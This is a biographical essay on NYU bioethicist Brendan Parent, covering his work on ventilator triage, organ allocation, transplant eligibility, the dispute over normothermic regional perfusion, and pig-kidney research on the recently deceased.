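# Brendan Parent, lawyer and bioethicist at NYU Grossman School of Medicine: career and work

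## Education, law school and early work in bioethics, to 2019

Brendan Parent is an American lawyer who works on the ethics of organ transplantation. He directs the Section of Medical Ethics at NYU Grossman School of Medicine in New York. His NYU Langone Health staff page, *Brendan Parent*, also lists him as an associate professor in the departments of population health and surgery.

Bioethics is the study of moral and legal questions in medicine and the life sciences. Philosophers, physicians, theologians and lawyers all work in the field. The lawyers work out what statutes permit and argue about how legislators should change them. These statutes determine when a person counts as dead, who may consent for a patient who can't, and whether a family can sue a doctor who followed a hospital's rationing plan. In a profile by the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance, an education group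 for the transplant field, Parent describes his own role modestly, saying that the main thing is to find the right questions and then let the people with a stake answer them. His 2017 papers on livers and on psychiatric illness also propose answers.

In most of medicine, a doctor owes each patient the best available care and need not ask who goes without, but a surgeon who gets an organ for her own patient has, in effect, taken it from someone else's. *Transplant eligibility for patients with affective and psychotic disorders* (Cahn-Fuller and Parent, 2017) put the US waiting list at over 120,000 people, of whom fewer than a third would get a transplant that year and about 22 died each day. The Hastings Center's *Ethics and Organ Transplantation* calls rationing unavoidable because of this shortage.

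The rationing happens at two points. First, a hospital's transplant team decides whether to put a patient on the national waiting list. Then allocation rules determine which waiting patient is offered a donated organ. Congress created a national network for this in 1984, and the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a private nonprofit, has run it under federal contract since 1986.

Most donated organs come from people who have died, and American law accepts two ways of determining death. In death by neurologic criteria, often called brain death, doctors establish that the whole brain has irreversibly stopped working. A ventilator keeps oxygen flowing and the heart still beats, so the organs stay in good condition until surgeons remove them. The other way is to establish that circulation has stopped and will not return. Donation after circulatory death (DCD) typically follows a decision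 to withdraw life support from a patient who is not brain dead. The organs start to deteriorate once blood stops circulating, so surgeons have a strong reason to begin quickly.

### From Santa Cruz to New York

Parent was studying developmental biology and philosophy at the University of California, Santa Cruz, when he took a course called "Bioethics in the 21st century", which the heads of philosophy and biochemistry taught together. He then designed his own major in bioethics, recruited faculty sponsors and got the university's regents to approve it. After college he worked as a motorcycle mechanic, as a bartender and, for a while, in television. He considered medical school but decided against it because, he told the Alliance, he could not have made rational decisions for people whose lives were immediately at stake. He applied only to law schools with bioethics programs.

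He chose Georgetown. In 2011, while still a student, he worked in the bioethics department of the National Institutes of Health, where he became interested in transplantation. He graduated in 2012 and moved to New York, where Arthur Caplan, one of the best-known medical ethicists in the country, was arriving to build a bioethics program at NYU. Parent got Caplan's address through a contact from the Santa Cruz course and wrote to him: "Hi, I want to be you one day. How do I do that?" Caplan was not hiring yet but told him to come by, and showed him ten projects. Parent picked two, one of them on organ donation and face transplants, and began writing for Caplan. By Parent's account, they have worked together ever since.

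His first post after law school was a one-year fellowship in 2012 at the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law, a panel of doctors, lawyers, clergy and others that advises the state on medical ethics. He then held a postdoctoral fellowship in NYU's Division of Medical Ethics. By April 2017 his papers listed his affiliation as the applied bioethics program at NYU's School of Professional Studies, where he taught. In 2020 the medical school made him its director of transplant ethics and policy research.

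His early work also covered sport and gene editing. He and Caplan produced *The Ethics of Sport*, published by Oxford University Press in 2016, which NYU Langone Health's *Transplant Ethics & Policy Members* lists among Caplan's recent books. Parent wrote a 2015 article on the ethical challenges of CRISPR, a tool for cutting and changing DNA at chosen points, and two 2019 papers, one on engineering heritable human genes and the other on gene doping in animals. Exaly's *Brendan Parent* (2024), a citation listing, shows 124 citations for the CRISPR article, more than for any of his other works except a 2022 report on pig kidneys.

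### The ventilator guidelines

At the Task Force, Parent worked on what he took to be an interesting "thought experiment": how hospitals should allocate ventilators if a pandemic left them with too few. He says he helped write up the result, the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015). The acknowledgements support this, listing him among ten "former legal interns". He was a junior contributor to a long project led by others. The state had published a first draft for adults in 2007, a clinical group began revising it in 2009, and the focus groups met in 2011, all before he arrived.

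The project addresses the conflict that drew him to transplantation, partly by splitting the doctor's job in two. The attending physician examines the patient and continues to care for them. A triage officer or committee, who never meets the patient, reviews the clinical data and decides who gets a machine.

The decision has three steps. The physician first checks the patient for conditions that cause immediate or near-immediate death even with aggressive treatment, and anyone who has one gets the lowest priority. The second step is to estimate the patient's risk of dying. For adults, this is based on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which assigns points for problems in six organ systems, up to a total of 24. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, a later simulation study, gives the New York score bands as 7 or less for the first tier, 8 to 11 for the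 second and 12 or more for the third.

The triage officer then assigns each patient a colour. Red patients get ventilators first because they will probably recover with one and probably die without one. Yellow patients are sicker, with uncertain prospects, and get any ventilators that remain. Blue patients have an excluding condition or a high risk of death, and receive other treatment and palliative care unless ventilators become available. Green patients don't need a ventilator.

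The last step is a time trial. Doctors reassess everyone on a ventilator after 48 hours, after 120 hours and every 48 hours after that, and a patient must be improving to keep the ventilator. If a red patient is waiting, the officer can withdraw a ventilator from a blue patient who has failed the reassessment, or from a yellow one if no blue patient is on a ventilator. A red patient never loses a ventilator. A lottery decides between patients with equal chances, except that a child may go first if the group includes both adults and children.

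The Task Force aimed to save the most lives, measured by survival of the acute illness, not by the years a patient might live afterwards. It rejected first-come-first-served allocation, priority for health workers, and old age as a reason to refuse treatment. Its preference for children as a tie-breaker is in tension with that last decision. The preference is also open to a legal objection, since the Center for HIV Law and Policy holds in its rationing principles for New York that federal and state law clearly prohibit allocating care by age.

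The guidelines were also voluntary. A doctor who followed them had no guarantee that a court would accept this as a defence, so the Task Force asked for legislation to protect staff from liability. The Task Force limited a patient's appeal before withdrawal to procedural errors, such as a decision that ignored a relevant clinical criterion.

Parent has called the guidelines one of the few cornerstones of triage during COVID-19, which is fair as a description of planning but less so of bedside use. Catholic Health's *Considerations for Allocating Medical Resources during Covid-19* (2020), the draft protocol of a Buffalo hospital system, openly adapts them. In *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023) report one case of ventilator rationing in the city during the spring 2020 surge.

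They also simulated what would have happened if one large hospital system had followed the rules. They took the records of 674 patients on ventilators and assumed that triage would begin once demand passed 250 machines, 95 percent of the system's pre-pandemic stock. Because the protocol's lotteries make every run different, they ran it 10,000 times. All the patients had actually received ventilators, so the researchers knew who had survived. Over 15 days, the protocol denied ventilators to, or withdrew them from, about 164 patients, nearly a quarter of the total. Of those, 44.4 percent had survived, compared with 34.8 percent of the patients who would have received the reallocated machines.

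That is the opposite of what a plan meant to save the most lives should do. The gap narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), and Walsh and colleagues had to treat missing organ scores as normal, so I would not rely on the exact figures.

The cause of the effect is clearer than its size. Nearly all the losses came at the reassessment stage, where the lottery drew from all blue patients alike. Many of those it picked had been on a ventilator for a week or more and were only moderately ill or failing to improve, and 60.6 percent of that group lived. When the researchers subdivided the blue category by current SOFA score, the share of would-be survivors among those who lost a ventilator fell to 25.3 percent, although about 24 more people lost one. One of the researchers, Kenneth Berkowitz, was among the experts the Task Force thanked in 2015.

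### Faces, hands and consent

In his postdoctoral work, Parent studied vascularized composite allotransplantation (VCA), the transplanting of a body part made of several tissues, such as a face, hand, uterus or penis. In *Social support criteria in vascularized composite allotransplantation versus solid organ transplantation*, Kimberly, Onuh and colleagues (2022) count only about 148 hand transplants worldwide, 48 face transplants, more than 70 uterus transplants and four penis transplants. These operations improve lives and rarely save them, yet recipients of a face or hand must take immunosuppressive drugs for as long as they keep the graft.

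The problem of consent is most acute for face donation. In an article from Northwestern University (2015), a member of the expert group that advised UNOS explains that its new guidance ruled out living donation of hands and faces because of the harm to the donor. Donors must therefore be dead, and someone has to speak for them. In American law a signed donor card is enough, but the organizations that recover organs long asked relatives routinely anyway because they feared lawsuits. Several states passed laws to stop families from overriding a donor's recorded wish.

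In a one-page piece from 2014, *Faces as Organ Donations: Who Has the Last Word?*, Parent considered whether a signed donor card or the family should decide if a face is donated. Relying on the card could mean removing the face of someone who had only kidneys in mind when signing, while leaving the decision to the family lets relatives override a choice the donor had made. Parent told the Alliance that his fellowship dealt with how to inform donors about these new kinds of donation. Informing donors would ease the problem before it reached their families. In 2018 he co-authored a paper on education's potential to enlarge the pool of face donors.

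The same doubt applies to genital organs. *En Bloc Surgical Dissection for Penile Transplantation for Trans-Men*, a surgical study on cadavers, leaves open whether surgeons may take them from donors who never specifically agreed to it. Parent published on military genital injuries in 2016 and on the ethics of penile transplantation in 2017. The main objection to the operation is that lifelong immunosuppression is too great a risk for a gain in quality of life. *Conventional Penile Reconstruction Versus Penile Allotransplantation*, a 2025 review, adds that hand and face recipients have no good conventional alternative, whereas surgeons can rebuild a penis by several methods with acceptable long-term results. With four cases as evidence, nobody can yet say how often the benefit would outweigh the risks of the drugs.

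### Who gets the liver

In 2017 Parent and Caplan joined a debate over how geography affected access to liver transplants. Livers went to the sickest patients first, according to a score called MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which uses three blood measurements to predict the risk of death without a transplant. But the ranking applied mainly within 11 regions whose borders reflected old relationships between hospitals. Parent and Caplan (2017) point out in *Fair is fair* that the median patient receiving a liver had a score of 23 in some regions, including states like Kentucky and Tennessee, and above 30 in others, including New York and California, where patients had to get much sicker to reach the top of the list.

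A UNOS committee proposed replacing the 11 regions with eight districts, drawn by computer simulation to even out those scores. Parent and Caplan supported the proposal. Their moral premise is that where someone lives is not in itself a reason to let them die sooner, and that a scarce national resource should go to those in greatest need. They spend most of the article responding to the transplant centres that stood to lose from the change.

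The centres said that longer journeys would damage livers. Parent and Caplan reply that the average trip would grow by about 15 minutes, with a median transport time of 1.8 hours. A chilled liver is generally thought to remain usable for six to ten hours. They also cite projections that cheaper care would more than offset more expensive transport, with a net saving of about 1.3 percent over five years. They answer the demand that livers stay local by saying that between 47 and 62.5 percent of recipients at the five busiest programs already came from outside the community, often because they could afford to travel.

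Opponents also argued that New York should sign up more donors before taking livers from other regions. The reply here is that regions with plenty of livers tend to have more deaths from guns, car crashes and strokes, and that even perfect donor recruitment would yield only 1,300 more livers nationally over six years, with over 17,000 people waiting.

These answers are good on transport but weaker on poverty. MELD scores measure need only among people on a waiting list. Parent and Caplan acknowledge that some people without access to health care, particularly in rural areas, never join one, and say that redistricting would not affect them. But if a region lists fewer of its sick people, its scores will understate its need, and a map drawn to equalize scores could send livers away from it. The forecast of more than 300 lives saved a year does not rule this out, because the simulation starts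 from the existing lists.

### Who gets on the list

The other 2017 paper is about the earlier step of getting onto the transplant waiting list. Surveys from the 1990s had found that more than half of US heart transplant programs would refuse any patient with active schizophrenia, and at least half of kidney and liver programs did the same. Cahn-Fuller and Parent could find no comprehensive survey since. Liver specialists in a narrower study disagreed, with 110 respondents saying unstable psychiatric illness should rule a patient out and 128 saying it should only count against them.

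They argue that a psychiatric diagnosis is a poor proxy for unreliability. A transplanted organ fails if the patient stops taking the drugs that protect it, but schizophrenia or depression does not directly damage the organ. A study of US veterans found the same rates of rejection and three-year survival in patients with and without serious mental illness. The evidence is mixed, though, and the paper also reports worse outcomes. Among heart recipients in one study, current depression was associated with a threefold rise in mortality. In a survey of 35 recipients with earlier psychotic disorders, seven attempted suicide after the transplant and two died by suicide.

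Cahn-Fuller and Parent partly accept the objection that organs are too scarce to risk on patients with worse odds. They agree that transplant teams may fairly refuse a candidate at high risk of suicide or with a long history of missed treatment, and that everyone should have to meet some minimum expected benefit. But they reject refusing patients by category. They note that adolescents skip their medication more often than adults or younger children, yet no one treats adolescence as a reason to deny a transplant; doctors assess each teenager and offer help. The comparison is a good argument against blanket bans, but it gives less support to their stricter demand that teams use only factors shown to *cause* bad outcomes. Much of what doctors know about transplant risk, including the factors the paper recommends, comes from correlations.

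One of those recommended factors was social support, meaning friends or relatives who can drive a patient to appointments and make sure they take their medication. Two years later, Parent went further in a commentary titled *Augment Social Support for Transplant, Do Not Penalize Its Absence*. Kimberly and colleagues summarize an earlier article in the same journal, which found insufficient evidence linking support to transplant outcomes and warned that the requirement burdens already disadvantaged people most.

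In *Why It is Important to Consider Social Support*, Maldonado argued for keeping social support as a criterion. Failure to follow treatment accounts for up to a quarter of deaths after the initial recovery, he writes, and adherence is 1.74 times higher among patients from cohesive families. He is particularly doubtful about augmenting support, because a hospital can send a car, but someone still has to get the patient out of bed and dressed in time to meet it. Programs that tried to do this for everyone would be overstretched, to the detriment of other candidates. This is a strong practical objection to Parent's remedy, but it shows only that help at home is expensive, and a patient who lacks it may still do well. Kimberly and colleagues, who work at NYU, suggest that support may deserve more weight for face or hand transplants, since patients can live without the surgery.

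Most transplant centres have kept the requirement. In *A National Survey of Transplant Social Workers on Social Support Assessment*, published in 2026, 90.7 percent of respondents said that their centre requires at least one support person before listing a patient, but 60.3 percent said that their centre had listed someone against a social worker's advice that the support was inadequate. Maldonado disagrees with the critics but shares their complaint about this inconsistency, and wants a single national standard.

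## Organ recovery after the heart stops: the dispute over restarting circulation, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, Parent was appointed director of transplant ethics and policy research, leading a program that covers subjects from the choice of transplant candidates to the financing of operations. Its members develop policies with the university's transplant institute and plastic surgery department, according to NYU Langone Health's *Transplant Ethics & Policy Projects*. This keeps the ethicists close to new procedures, but it also means they sometimes judge their colleagues' work. NYU surgeons are among Parent's co-authors on restarting circulation after the heart stops, the subject that has involved him most in national policy.

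Outside the program, he also serves as an independent living donor advocate, looking after the interests of people who offer a kidney or part of a liver and taking no part in treating the recipients. The National Kidney Foundation lists him on its Transplant Advisory Committee, and he has served on the National Donation Leadership Council of the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance. He helped the Alliance plan a one-day forum in Philadelphia in March 2023 on normothermic regional perfusion (NRP), which restarts blood flow in part of a donor's body after death. The forum drew more than 200 registrations.

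### How the procedure works

NRP begins as an ordinary donation after circulatory death. Doctors withdraw life support and, once the patient's heart has stopped, wait five minutes without intervening, to be sure it will not restart on its own. *The Ethical Conundrums of Normothermic Regional Perfusion*, published in Currents, cites an international study of 480 patients in which nobody had circulation after five minutes. The doctors then declare death, and the recovery team takes over.

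Thoracoabdominal NRP has caused most of the argument. Surgeons open the chest and clamp the three arteries that branch off the arch of the aorta and supply the head and arms. They connect the donor's large blood vessels to a pump that adds oxygen to the blood and returns it warm. The heart usually starts beating again in the donor's chest. In abdominal NRP, surgeons block the aorta near the diaphragm so the pump supplies the liver and kidneys while the heart stays still.

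NRP shortens the time organs spend warm and without blood, and it lets surgeons see how an organ performs before they accept it. For example, *Contemporary strategies for donor heart preservation in heart transplantation* explains that they can check a beating heart with ultrasound. Many early recipients of livers from circulatory-death donors had bile duct complications, which discouraged some hospitals from using these livers. The review *Liver transplantation* reports that NRP reduces these complications and improves graft survival compared with chilling the liver.

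Surgeons can instead remove the heart and restart it in a machine outside the body, without restarting the donor's circulation. The machine adds expense, though, and NRP also preserves the abdominal organs in the same operation.

### The word "irreversible"

Most US states base their legal definition of death on the Uniform Determination of Death Act (UDDA), a model statute from 1980. Under the UDDA, a person is dead after either "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Doctors must determine death by "accepted medical standards".

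Taken literally, the circulatory test is hard to reconcile even with ordinary donation, because doctors could sometimes restart a heart five minutes after it stops. They don't try because the patient or the family has decided against further treatment. Transplant doctors have therefore interpreted "irreversible" as "permanent", meaning that circulation will not return by itself and nobody will restore it. But NRP restores circulation in the same body, minutes after a doctor has declared death on the ground that it had stopped permanently.

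In 2019, Parent co-wrote an article on recovering lungs after circulatory death. In January 2020, he, Caplan, the NYU heart surgeon Nader Moazami and five others published *Ethical and logistical concerns for establishing NRP-cDCD heart transplantation*, which considered how American hospitals could adopt a practice that was already standard in some other countries. They acknowledged that restarting circulation appears to challenge the legal definition of death. They answered that circulation must have stopped permanently as far as any effort to save the patient's life is concerned, and that surgeons must tie off the main vessels to the brain so that it goes on losing its function, as it would have done without the pump.

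They attached the condition that nobody raise donation until the family has decided, without pressure, to withdraw life support. They also required that the people who authorize donation understand the procedure well enough to genuinely agree to it, and that separate teams care for the patient and recover the organs.

In June of the following year, the American College of Physicians (2021), the largest medical specialty organization in the country, called for a pause in NRP. It said a more accurate name for NRP would be "organ retrieval after cardiopulmonary arrest and the induction of brain death". The college worried that NRP breaks the dead donor rule, under which surgeons may take vital organs only from people who have died, and that it treats a patient merely as a means of helping others.

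Parent replied with Caplan, Moazami and Robert Montgomery, the surgeon who leads NYU's transplant institute, in *Response to American College of Physician's statement on the ethics of transplant* (2022). They agreed that the college had raised critical issues but called several of its conclusions flawed. They argued that NRP respects both the dead donor rule and the legal definition of death.

Much of this disagreement is about the clamps. If surgeons restarted circulation without them, blood would reach the brain and some function might return. The college therefore holds that whoever closes the clamps is bringing about the death of the brain. Defenders of NRP can reply that in ordinary donation after circulatory death, the donor's brain also gets no blood once the heart has stopped. The clamps deprive the NRP donor of nothing, because without the donation no one would use a pump to restart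 circulation. This is a good answer to the charge of harm, provided the clamps work. The philosopher Turan (2025), in *Thoracoabdominal normothermic regional perfusion*, goes further than Parent did and argues that hospitals that can afford the procedure and carry it out properly have a moral duty to offer it.

The argument that only the brain's blood supply matters is a weaker answer to the legal charge. The first test in the UDDA concerns circulation, without specifying where the blood goes, and the pump restores circulation to most of the body. The argument in effect relies on the second test, the loss of all brain functions, but doctors don't examine an NRP donor for that before they declare death. Glazier and Capron (2022), in *Normothermic regional perfusion and US legal standards for determining death*, an editorial in the same issue of the journal as Parent's reply, concluded that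 the procedure and the law "are not aligned". Alexandra Glazier works for New England Donor Services, which recovers organs, so the objection also came from within transplantation.

Defenders of NRP responded that same year that the procedure is legal under existing law and that the UDDA needs no change. They argued that the patient has died by the circulatory standard before anyone turns on a pump, and that the pump only helps carry out a decision to donate. The UDDA's reference to accepted medical standards gives them some support, since doctors have long accepted permanence as the working test. But it is hard to call NRP accepted practice while the college opposes it. Parent and his colleagues made a stronger argument about the ethics of NRP than about the meaning of the statute.

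The American College of Physicians has not changed its position. In 2023 it recommended that the need for organs should not govern the criteria for determining death, according to its *New ACP Paper Addresses Ethical Issues in Determining Death*.

The ethical defence also depends on the factual claim that no blood reaches the brain. Small vessels could in principle carry some blood around the clamps. Dr. Peled, a critic, told MDedge that nobody knows for certain whether even a very small flow could support consciousness. Claire Morgan, a transplant surgeon on the national transplant network's Patient Affairs Committee, has since reported to the government cases in which, she says, blood reached the brain and donors showed signs of life.

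### What families are told

Parent told the Alliance in early 2023 that his original position came with many caveats. "I think there is a way to do this ethically," he said, but he wanted more research on what donor families hear about NRP, how they feel about it and what the public thinks.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has since funded Parent to study donor authorization for NRP and public perceptions of it. The grant, R01HL173157, is an R01, the agency's standard award for projects that investigators propose. ScienceDex, a database of research awards, lists $782,600 for the 2024 fiscal year and $721,200 for 2026, the grant's third year. It also shows Parent's total NIH funding passing $2 million in 2026. The grant does not appear to have produced published results yet.

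Interviews with 20 executives of organ procurement organizations, the regional bodies that approach families and arrange organ recovery, provide some evidence of what families hear. iPerfusion's *Organ Procurement Organization Perspectives on Normothermic Regional Perfusion Practices* summarizes the interviews, which took place in March and April 2024. Some organizations told families that surgeons would block vessels or that the heart might beat again. Others said only that the organs would receive blood inside the body, and gave more detail if relatives asked. Executives who favoured saying less did not want to add to grieving families' distress.

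The researchers recruited these executives from organizations represented at a national forum on NRP, so they may have been more favorable to the procedure than most, and they were describing their own practice. Even so, their varied answers are hard to reconcile with the condition Parent set in 2020. Relatives told only that a machine will perfuse the organs don't learn what ethicists dispute about the procedure.

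### The national workgroup

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the national transplant network, took up the ethics first. In its *Ethical Analysis of Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (2024), OPTN set out conditions for ethical practice and tried to weigh the gain in organs against public trust. Rules for surgeons came later, after complaints about patient safety. In September 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, sent a letter ordering it to form a workgroup on normothermic regional perfusion (NRP). HRSA (2025) noted in the letter that 29 procurement organizations had named 11 outside companies that supported NRP, and that only two were business members of the network.

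Parent joined the workgroup and attended at least nine of its meetings between November 2025 and May 2026. The minutes rarely identify speakers other than the chair and the network's president, so his part in the decisions is unclear.

The group first discussed the clamps and agreed that cutting the vessels is the only way to guarantee that no blood reaches the brain, according to the 17 November minutes in OPTN's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion (NRP) Workgroup Meeting Summary* (2025). Once a surgeon has cut an artery above the clamp and left it open, any blood that leaks past the clamp drains out, and there is no pressure to push it upward. The members recognized that this is harder in children and in patients with a high body mass index.

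A week later an outside expert, whom OPTN does not name, told the group that this was not enough. The expert said that nobody had data on how often the technique fails and that surgeons were checking their own work. The expert also doubted that joining a donor registry amounts to agreeing to NRP, and wanted the procedure either suspended or treated as research. One member agreed with most of this and said their views had evolved. The presenter replied that recent publications showed no sign of that change. The minutes do not identify the member, and Parent was one of eight members present.

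The workgroup adopted some of these points but did not require brain monitoring. OPTN's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion (NRP) Workgroup* (2026), the minutes for 27 January, gives three reasons: no available method was sufficiently feasible or validated, monitoring could give false reassurance, and doctors would have no clear response to a reading that suggested brain activity. The first two reasons are substantial, but the third is hard to reconcile with the group's decision in March, recorded by OPTN, that hospitals must have a plan for signs of life, including returning the patient to the hospital's care if necessary. Hospitals could use the same plan after a worrying reading on a monitor. The members supported more research, particularly with electrodes that record the brain's electrical activity.

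They also agreed in March to prohibit paralysing drugs during NRP, because a donor's attempt to breathe could be the first sign that blood has reached the brain. In May, the network's president sent hospitals this advice, along with instructions to cut and drain the vessels, in *A Message to the OPTN Community* (Magee, 2026).

The workgroup agreed to much of what Parent had asked for on disclosure in 2020. Families must hear about NRP whenever surgeons may use it, in language a sixth-grader could follow. The explanation must cover the risks, the safeguards against blood reaching the brain, and the effect on the organs, including that the heart may start working again. After some debate, the group decided that hospitals' plans should address the rare case of a donor showing signs of life, but that the consent language should not. A family could therefore learn that the technique might fail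 without being told that the donor might show signs of life.

### Does a donor card cover it?

Many donors never have this conversation, because they registered years earlier, often when they got a driver's licence. Lawyers call this binding decision first-person authorization. In July 2025, Parent and the lawyer Christina Strong led a webinar for the Alliance on what counts as a genuine objection to it, and on what to do when someone questions or retracts a donor's designation. NRP adds a problem similar to one Parent had met with face transplants, since people who registered may never have imagined the procedure. Several workgroup members made this point in June 2026, according to OPTN.

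A lawyer for the network's support contractor answered them in July, at a meeting that Parent is not listed as attending. State donation laws follow a model statute, the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, which requires authorization for a gift after death rather than informed consent, the fuller standard that protects living patients. According to OPTN, the lawyer likened authorization to a will and said that NRP needs no separate permission, even when a relative accepts donation but objects to NRP. The law does not require disclosure either, though the lawyer thought it important for public acceptance. The workgroup still included a minimum list of disclosures.

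This reasoning holds only if the donor is dead when the pump starts, which the critics dispute. If they are right, surgeons are operating on a living patient, so the comparison to a will does not apply, and a longer consent form would not resolve that. In May, with Parent present, the workgroup agreed that anything surgeons do before death, such as placing tubes in the patient's vessels, requires informed consent.

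Parent's program at NYU has been hosting meetings on how to update the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act. Topics include whole-body donation, the recovery of eggs and sperm after death, and decisions for patients who have nobody to speak for them. The meetings also address how to reconcile a person's wishes about dying with their wishes about donation, which bears directly on NRP. A patient may want to die peacefully with family present and also want their organs to be used as fully as possible, but preparations for donation can intrude on a peaceful death. NYU's transplant ethics conference, set for 22 October 2026, also had the act on its program, along with perfusion after circulatory death and the experiences of donor families, according to Medical Futility Blog's *NYU Transplant Ethics & Policy Conference* (2026).

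On 6 November 2026 the network's board approved the first phase of a national NRP policy, to take effect on 6 December. NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) reports that surgeons are to cut the vessels to the brain as well as clamp them, and that the policy recommends against paralysing drugs. Morgan doubts it adds much protection, because most surgeons already did both. She also objects that the board acted on an emergency basis before the public could comment, although Magee had told members in May that any NRP proposal would go through a comment period. Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at HRSA, calls the policy an important first step and says NRP is safe if surgeons do it properly. The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross still thinks NRP means taking organs from people "who are no longer dead".

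## Pig organs and research on the recently deceased, 2020 to 2026

Surgeons use NRP to restart a dead donor's circulation and save organs for someone else. In research on the recently deceased, scientists instead ventilate the body of someone who has died by neurologic criteria so they can test a treatment before anyone tries it on a living patient. Parent came to this subject through manufactured lungs and then moved on to pig kidneys.

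### Testing manufactured organs

He and Caplan formed an expert working group with support from United Therapeutics, an American biotechnology company. NYU Langone Health lists the group's four questions. Could doctors ventilate a body donated for research and pump blood through it, keeping it as close to normal as technology allows? Should they do this in a hospital or at an organ procurement organization? Could surgeons then implant a manufactured lung and see how well it exchanged gases over a day, a week or months? And could the research go ahead without the family's specific consent if the dead person had registered as an organ donor without mentioning research, and the organs had gone too long without blood to help a patient?

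The group wrote a report for the company and an article for the Journal of Medical Ethics, which appeared online in 2019 and in print in 2020. They argued that animal experiments can't establish how a manufactured organ will behave in a human body, and that an experiment on a dead body puts no patient at risk. Evans (2019), in *Bioengineered Organ Research on the Recently Deceased*, quotes their view that researchers may maintain a body for "hours to a few days" if they select the deceased by appropriate criteria and treat both the dead and their decision-makers with respect.

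Parent told Evans that in most states, people who register as organ donors also authorize the use of their bodies for education and research. He doubted that many of them realize it, so he wanted researchers to ask the family as well, though he thought the law did not strictly require it. Researchers could use a body only if its organs were unsuitable for transplantation. Kimberly and Parent (2019) added in *Take care when testing manufactured organs on the deceased* that hospitals and procurement organizations must be open about their roles, because Americans have a long history of obtaining bodies by deceit.

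An institutional review board (IRB), which approves a hospital's research on people, exists to protect living subjects. Parent therefore preferred a separate committee, like the one the University of Pittsburgh had set up by 2002, that would consider the rights of surviving relatives and the demands on hospital staff.

United Therapeutics had an obvious interest in the answers. The article disclosed the company's support, though Kimberly and Parent listed no competing interests in their post about it. The choice of questions deserves the most suspicion, since all four are about what researchers may do and how, and none is about whether the money would save more lives elsewhere. The answers were less convenient for the company, because the group had considered studies lasting months but endorsed a few days, and because approaching families makes it harder to find bodies. The group also had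 members from outside NYU, including the ethicist James Childress of the University of Virginia, but the company had still paid for its advice.

### Two pig kidneys

In 2021 Montgomery's team at NYU transplanted pig kidneys into two people who were dead by neurologic criteria. The New England Journal of Medicine published the results in 2022, and Exaly lists Parent among the authors. He had helped write the ethical case for this kind of study before coauthoring one, so he isn't an independent judge of it.

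The pigs lacked one gene, which makes a sugar that human antibodies attack. According to the review *Xeno kidney*, surgeons placed pig thymus under the outer layer of each kidney two months before the transplants. The thymus trains immune cells, and the team hoped it would train the recipient's cells to tolerate the organ. The recipients got standard anti-rejection drugs and a blood thinner.

Surgeons attached the kidney to blood vessels in the upper leg, as *Xenotransplantation becoming reality* describes, and followed it for 54 hours. The kidney made urine, and levels of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when kidneys fail, were normal. According to *Porcine xenotransplantation in the clinical era*, filtration improved in the two recipients and repeated biopsies showed no acute rejection.

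This was good evidence that a pig kidney could escape the immediate rejection that had ruined earlier attempts. But the surgeons had left the recipient's own kidneys in place, so they couldn't tell whether the pig kidney could keep someone alive on its own. Another team tested that in *Normal Graft Function After Pig-to-Human Kidney Xenotransplant*. They removed both kidneys from a dead man, stopped dialysis and gave him two kidneys from a pig with ten gene edits. His creatinine fell from 3.9 milligrams per decilitre to 1.9 within a day, and to a normal 1.1 after two days.

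Fifty-four hours was also too short to detect slower kinds of rejection or to find out whether the thymus had any effect. An infection could be missed too, since a pig virus might take weeks to appear.

### From days to months

The next experiments ran much longer. In one, a pig kidney with attached thymus kept working in a dead body for 61 days, far beyond the limit in the 2020 article. Rebecca Pentz, a research ethicist at Emory University, told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that early guidelines had allowed several days at most so that families would not have to postpone a memorial service. She said xenotransplant researchers want at least six weeks. If the limit exists for the family's sake, a family that understands the delay can presumably accept it, but the researchers must then explain very clearly what they are asking.

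In *Respecting and learning from the dead* (2023), Parent, Homan and colleagues imagine how research on the recently deceased could go wrong. A sister authorizes a three-week gene therapy experiment on her dead brother, who wanted an open casket and his best suit. The researchers say this should not be a problem. At first she gets daily reports that "the patient" is doing great. After a week, the coordinator phones late at night to say the study has to stop. A side effect has disfigured the body, and the researchers must test it for viruses before she can learn whether there will be a funeral or only a cremation.

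The researchers in this story asked permission and got it, but they promised too much and talked about a dead man as though he might recover. They hurt his sister, who, like him, isn't a research subject, so the usual protections don't cover her.

Pentz, who wrote the accompanying journal article with Parent and others, suggests questions for a review committee. Could the researchers use animals or living volunteers instead? Why does the study need to last so long? Will it affect the care of living patients in the same unit, and can a nurse refuse to take part? Relatives need to know when they can hold a service and whether they may visit, since visitors could need long-term monitoring for infection.

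Currien MacDonald of the research-review company WCG warned Kusterbeck that IRBs may confuse this work with research on living people, and that IRB rules could block ethical studies. His concerns support Parent's preference for a separate committee. But Parent and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that nobody had compared how such committees work or who sits on them, and that little was known about what families go through.

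Researchers have started to fill the gap. *The INTEGRITY guidelines* set out eight principles for research involving deceased donors, beginning with respect for the dignity of human beings and their bodies. In 2025 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) awarded $762,747 to Macey Levan, Parent's colleague at NYU, to study donors' relatives and bedside staff and write protocols for dealing with them. NYU had already run an eight-week study, according to NHLBI's *Developing Engagement Protocols for Donor Family Members and Healthcare Staff*, and it would have been better to do Levan's research before then.

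### Moving to living patients

United Therapeutics now leads the first clinical trial of pig kidneys that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved, according to the International Bar Association's *Xenotransplantation and the law*. In October 2025, surgeons in New York transplanted a pig kidney into a living patient as part of a clinical trial, Piotrowska reports in *Why Not Grow Human Organs in Pigs?*

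Before the trials began, Parent told Kusterbeck that some groups believed they had reached a consensus on the ethics, and asked whose consensus should matter. He wanted every candidate to have an advocate with no connection to the research team, a role similar to his own work advising living donors. He also wanted ethicists to interview candidates, families and the public before anyone wrote the consent forms. The public has a stake because an infection could spread from a recipient to people who never agreed to the risk.

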